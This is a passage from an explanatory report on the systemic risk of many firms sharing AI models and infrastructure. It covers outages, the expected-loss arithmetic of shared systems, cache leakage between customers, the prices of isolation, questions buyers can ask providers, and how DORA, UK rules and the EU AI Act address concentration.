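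A drop in SAR could mean that the models have become more alike, or only that this search works better on them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with other attacks, which makes the second explanation less likely. One of those comparisons adds little evidence because it used different sets of harmful requests before and after training.

Even the highest figure in the table is a small obstacle, because an attacker who can find one jailbreak can probably find five or six. An attacker who needs only one weak system also benefits when there are more kinds of system to try, as in Birman and Schneider's office network.

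### Outages

The failures described so far are wrong or harmful answers from models that are running normally. Users of a shared mechanism can also lose it altogether. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its monitoring software on Windows computers. The software ran in the operating system's kernel, so the error crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

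A hospital that had used another company's security software on half its computers would have kept that half running. Installing a second product alongside CrowdStrike's on every computer would not have helped, because CrowdStrike's would still have crashed them all. Similarly, a second model protects against an outage if it can take over from the first, but an application that needs answers from both stops when either one does. CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage even if every computer ran its software, by sending the file to a small group of computers first. It later adopted staged releases for such files.

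Model providers have had similar failures. OpenAI traced an outage on 10 June 2025 to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its GPU servers off from the network. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API both returned errors for much of the day. An application that could switch to another provider would have avoided most of these errors. Switching would have helped even if the backup model had the same weaknesses as OpenAI's, because the backup only needed to be running.

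Switching is also easier after an outage than after a wrong answer. Software can detect when a provider stops replying. But when two models give different answers, someone has to work out which is right, and when they make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

Two providers can depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many companies, made both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unreachable for many users. Suppose each of two providers is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a supplier they share, the overlap rises to about four and a half hours. That is about 20 times as long, but still only about a tenth of the downtime a customer with one provider would have.

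A company has to test its application on the second model and make sure it will have enough capacity there when other customers switch at the same time. It also needs a separate route to each provider. If all its requests go through one gateway, the application stops when the gateway fails, no matter how many models are behind it.

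## How to weigh the savings of sharing against the added risk

A second model, a separate route or a private server is worth paying for only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a thousand firms each run their own system, and each system has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs its owner $1 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If the firms all share one system with the same chance of failure and the same loss per firm, the expected loss is still $10 million.

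The pattern of losses is very different, though. If separate systems fail independently, the group loses between $4 million and $16 million in about 96 years out of 100. With the shared system, it loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

The firms could insure each other against independent failures. If each paid $20,000 into a fund, the $20 million would fall short in fewer than one year in 600. But the fund would cover only 2% of the losses from a shared failure. To cover them all, each firm would have to pay in $1 million, the full amount of its own loss, and so would gain nothing from pooling.

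### What changes the answer

Sharing may make failure less likely, because one expert team can maintain a system better than a thousand small teams can. If sharing lowers the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $2 million.

A shared system is also a more attractive target. Suppose breaking into any one system costs an attacker $50,000, and each firm's data is worth $20,000 to them. They would lose $30,000 by attacking a single firm's system, but would make almost $20 million by attacking one shared by a thousand firms. They would still make $15 million if the shared system were a hundred times as expensive to break into.

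A thousand simultaneous failures may also cost more than a thousand separate ones. When many firms fail at once, repair staff are in short supply and customers of one failed firm can't turn to another. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists collective harm greater than the sum of individual harms as one of four criteria for systemic risk. The last two rows of this table assume that each firm loses three times as much when all of them fail together.

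| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Pattern of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, 1% chance each | $10 million | Usually $4 million to $16 million every year |
| Shared system, 1% chance | $10 million | $1 billion about once in 100 years |
| Shared system, 0.2% chance | $2 million | $1 billion about once in 500 years |
| Shared system, 0.2% chance, triple losses | $6 million | $3 billion about once in 500 years |
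| Shared system, 0.5% chance because of extra attacks, triple losses | $15 million | $3 billion about once in 200 years |

A firm also has to count what it saves by sharing and what it may lose through leaks to other tenants. Let p be the yearly chance of failure on its own system and q the chance on the shared one. Let L be the cost of a separate failure, m the number of times worse a simultaneous failure is, s the yearly saving and ℓ the expected yearly cost of leaks. Sharing is cheaper on average if

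s > (qm − p)L + ℓ.

In the last row of the table, (qm − p)L is (0.015 − 0.01) × $1 million, or $5,000. If the firm also faces a 0.1% yearly chance of a leak that would cost it $2 million, ℓ is $2,000, and sharing has to save more than $7,000 a year to be worthwhile. In the third row, (qm − p)L is −$8,000, so sharing is worthwhile even if it saves no money, as long as the expected cost of leaks is below $8,000.

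The hardest number to estimate is q. A thousand independent systems would have about ten failures a year at a 1% annual failure rate and about two at 0.2%, so one year's records would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart. A single shared system has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure at the higher rate and a 98% chance at the lower one, so ten years without a failure is almost no evidence that its rate is the lower one. To be 95% confident from its record alone that the rate is below 0.2%, the firms would need about 1,500 years without a failure. They have to rely instead on indirect evidence, such as near misses, test results and how well the provider handled smaller faults.

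### Who gains and who bears the risk

A provider can keep whatever part of the saving customers can't get more cheaply elsewhere. In the earlier batching example, a customer with three requests at a time used about a hundred times as much processor time per token on a private copy as on a shared one. That customer would be better off paying the provider ten times what its tokens cost to produce than running a private copy. Competition between providers limits how much they can keep, but customers can't tell from the price per token how much of the saving they receive.

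Suppose a gateway lets two customers share cached text. It charges both the ordinary $8 per million input tokens, but the provider charges the gateway only $0.20 per million for text that one customer reuses from the other. The gateway keeps the difference, and each customer bears the risk that the other will find out what it sent.

The provider may also bear little of the loss. Suppose its contracts limit compensation to one year's fees, and each of the thousand firms pays $50,000 a year. If the shared system fails, the firms lose $1 billion and the provider pays them at most $50 million. If the chance of failure is 0.2% a year, a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth $2 million a year to the customers but would save the provider at most $100,000 a year in expected compensation. The provider would have little reason to spend $500,000 on the safeguard unless it expected a failure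 to drive customers away.

Customers can't easily press for the safeguard because they can't see whether it exists. Gu and colleagues needed hundreds of timed requests to detect a shared cache from outside, and even then the method could miss one. A customer has no comparable way to check which other tenants are on the same processor, or whether the hypervisor has the latest fixes.

Each firm also leaves out part of the harm when it chooses a supplier. A firm with a 1% chance of losing $1 million has the same expected loss whether it fails alone or with everyone else. If simultaneous failures leave the public unable to make payments, much of the extra harm falls on people who had no say in the choice of supplier.

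### What less sharing costs

Providers publish prices for some of the milder forms of separation. The following table compares prices for the leading models on two lists from late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Token prices are per million input tokens. A cache write stores text, and a cache read reuses it.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
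| Ordinary input | $8 | $8 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Short cache write | $10 for 5 minutes | $10 for 30 minutes |
| Long cache write | $16 for 1 hour | $20 for 12 hours |
| Processing in a chosen region | 10% extra (US only) | 10% extra |
| Container for running code | $0.05 an hour after 1,550 free hours a month | From $0.03 per 20-minute session |

We can use these prices to estimate what a separate cache costs a customer. Suppose a firm's coding agent starts every request with 20,000 tokens of public instructions that many other firms also use. Storing them for an hour on Fable 5.2 costs 32 cents, while reading them from a cache another customer had already filled would cost 0.4 cents. If the firm uses the agent for 2,000 hours a year, its own cache would therefore cost about $630 more than a shared one. With OpenAI's 12-hour write, the firm would pay once per working day, and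 the extra cost over 250 days would be about $98.

If a leak through the cache would cost the firm $1 million, paying $630 for a separate cache makes sense when it reduces the yearly chance of that leak by more than 0.063 percentage points. Customers who connect to these two companies directly don't have to make this choice, because both already keep organisations' caches separate. These customers pay for the separation through their own cache writes.

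The regional surcharge pays for processing requests in a particular region, which may be necessary to comply with the law, but other customers in that region can still use the same machines. OpenAI also charges 10% extra for endpoints that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Google charges 10% extra for a dedicated server, which does keep other customers off the machine.

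Stronger separation is harder to price. Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models, offers several tiers, but AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only the standard pay-per-token tier as available for that model, not the reserved tier. Anthropic tells customers who host managed agents themselves to ask its sales staff for a price. A buyer may need a quote before comparing the cost of a private arrangement with the loss it would prevent.

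Some customers save money by accepting delays, which let the provider run their work when its shared machines have spare capacity. Anthropic halves its token prices for large jobs that don't need an immediate answer. On some models, OpenAI takes 30% off if it has two hours to finish a background request and 40% off if it has eight. A customer that handles its most sensitive requests separately might recover some of the cost of doing so by accepting delays on the rest.

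### Questions a buyer can ask

Saltzer and Schroeder objected that someone has to certify a shared mechanism to every user's satisfaction. Most customers can't inspect a provider's systems, but they can ask what such a certification would have to show.

| Question | What a useful answer includes | How the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| What do customers share? | Weights, processors, caches, memory stores and training data, each listed separately, plus outside suppliers | Compare the answer with the contract and the provider's list of subcontractors |
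| Who can write to it? | Everyone whose requests, files or feedback can change what another customer receives | Save a harmless marker from one account and look for it from another |
| Does one customer's secret data affect what others observe? | Where the provider enforces separation, and whether that includes response times | Send the same long text from two accounts and compare cached-token counts and delays |
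| How fast can the provider repair it? | Time from report to fix, and whether updates go to a small group first | Read its reports on past incidents |
| Can the customer replace it? | A tested alternative with enough capacity and a separate route | Run the application on the alternative for a day |

Encryption protects stored text from someone who copies the disk, but it does not hide differences in response times. A provider's assurance that data is encrypted therefore doesn't show whether one customer can observe another's activity.

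How much a quick repair helps depends on the harm. If an outage costs a firm $1 million a day, shortening it from a day to two hours lowers the loss to about $83,000. A quick repair does much less for a firm whose trade secrets have leaked, because the recipient still knows them. A public information service might therefore accept a shared cache but insist on a tested backup, while a law firm may care more about separation.

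One audit can serve all the customers only if it tests the requirements of the most demanding one. Evidence that customers can't read each other's files may be enough for a retailer, but not for a hospital that also needs to hide whether a particular patient's record was in use.

### What the rules require

NIST's control SA-8(2) requires least common mechanism, but each organisation names the systems or components it applies to, so an organisation could apply it to its own software and leave out a hosted model. The guidance, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, mainly covers leakage and interference, including the risk that one program corrupts shared data that others depend on. It describes the principle as helping with covert storage channels but does not mention timing channels, which NIST covers separately in SC-31, its control on covert channel analysis.

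Financial regulators have focused on common failure. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to withstand and recover from technology disruptions, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Before signing a technology contract, a firm must assess the contract's risks, including whether it adds to concentration, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. If the service supports critical or important functions, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it would have several contracts with the same supplier or closely connected suppliers, according to Advisera's *Article 29*.

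A customer with several contracts for AI models may still depend on a single model or a single cloud company. Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A bank that uses two of these routes may be able to keep working when one fails, but a flaw in Claude's weights affects both. A bank that rents two different models through one cloud company may be able to switch models if one has a flaw, but an outage at that company can cut off both.

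Article 29 also applies to one firm at a time. A thousand banks could each reasonably decide that they have only one contract with a popular supplier and could replace that supplier, though they could not all move to the same alternative at once. DORA therefore lets the EU's financial supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. The supervisors chose the first of these suppliers using financial firms' registers of contracts, and considered each supplier's importance to the financial system and how easily firms could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

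The resulting list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported in December 2026 that officials expected one to be added, without giving a date. It also described a Google Cloud outage in October that affected several European financial firms for hours, and a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches. Deadlines would give attackers less time to use a known flaw, but very short ones could discourage staged releases, which might have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update.

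The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Three regulators have jointly overseen Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle since 13 July 2026, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. The suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators can collect information and make and enforce rules, according to the government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They oversee only the suppliers' services to the financial sector, and banks are still responsible for checking their own suppliers.

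In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee later welcomed the first four designations but said specific AI firms might also need to be designated, as Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports.

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this risk partly by a model's reach and by whether harm can spread to products built on the model, but it includes only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model after considering other criteria, including its number of business users.

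Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act ties systemic risk too closely to capability. As newer models appear, an older one may no longer rank among the most advanced, even if just as many firms depend on it. Under their reading, wide use alone does not bring a model under the extra rules. They would define systemic risk without reference to how advanced a model is, and let lawmakers decide separately which providers should have the extra duties.

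Providers of the models that do qualify must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The accompanying code of practice names four risks that providers must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The list does not include a wrong answer that reaches a thousand ordinary business applications at once, although providers must also look for other systemic risks.

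| Rule | Leakage between customers | Concentration and common failure |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SA-8(2) | Main concern, in the components an organisation chooses | Covers one program corrupting data that others share |
| DORA | General security rules for financial firms | Checks before signing contracts and direct oversight of critical suppliers |
| UK critical third parties regime | Not its main purpose | Direct oversight of resilience at four suppliers |
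| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Requires cybersecurity, but does not specifically require separation between tenants | Requires assessment of systemic risks from the most advanced models |

The financial rules consider whether a firm can replace its supplier, not whether the replacement makes different mistakes. A bank with contracts with two unconnected AI companies may pass the concentration tests and keep working through an outage at either one. But models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, so the bank would also need to run both models on a sample of its past cases and count the errors they share.
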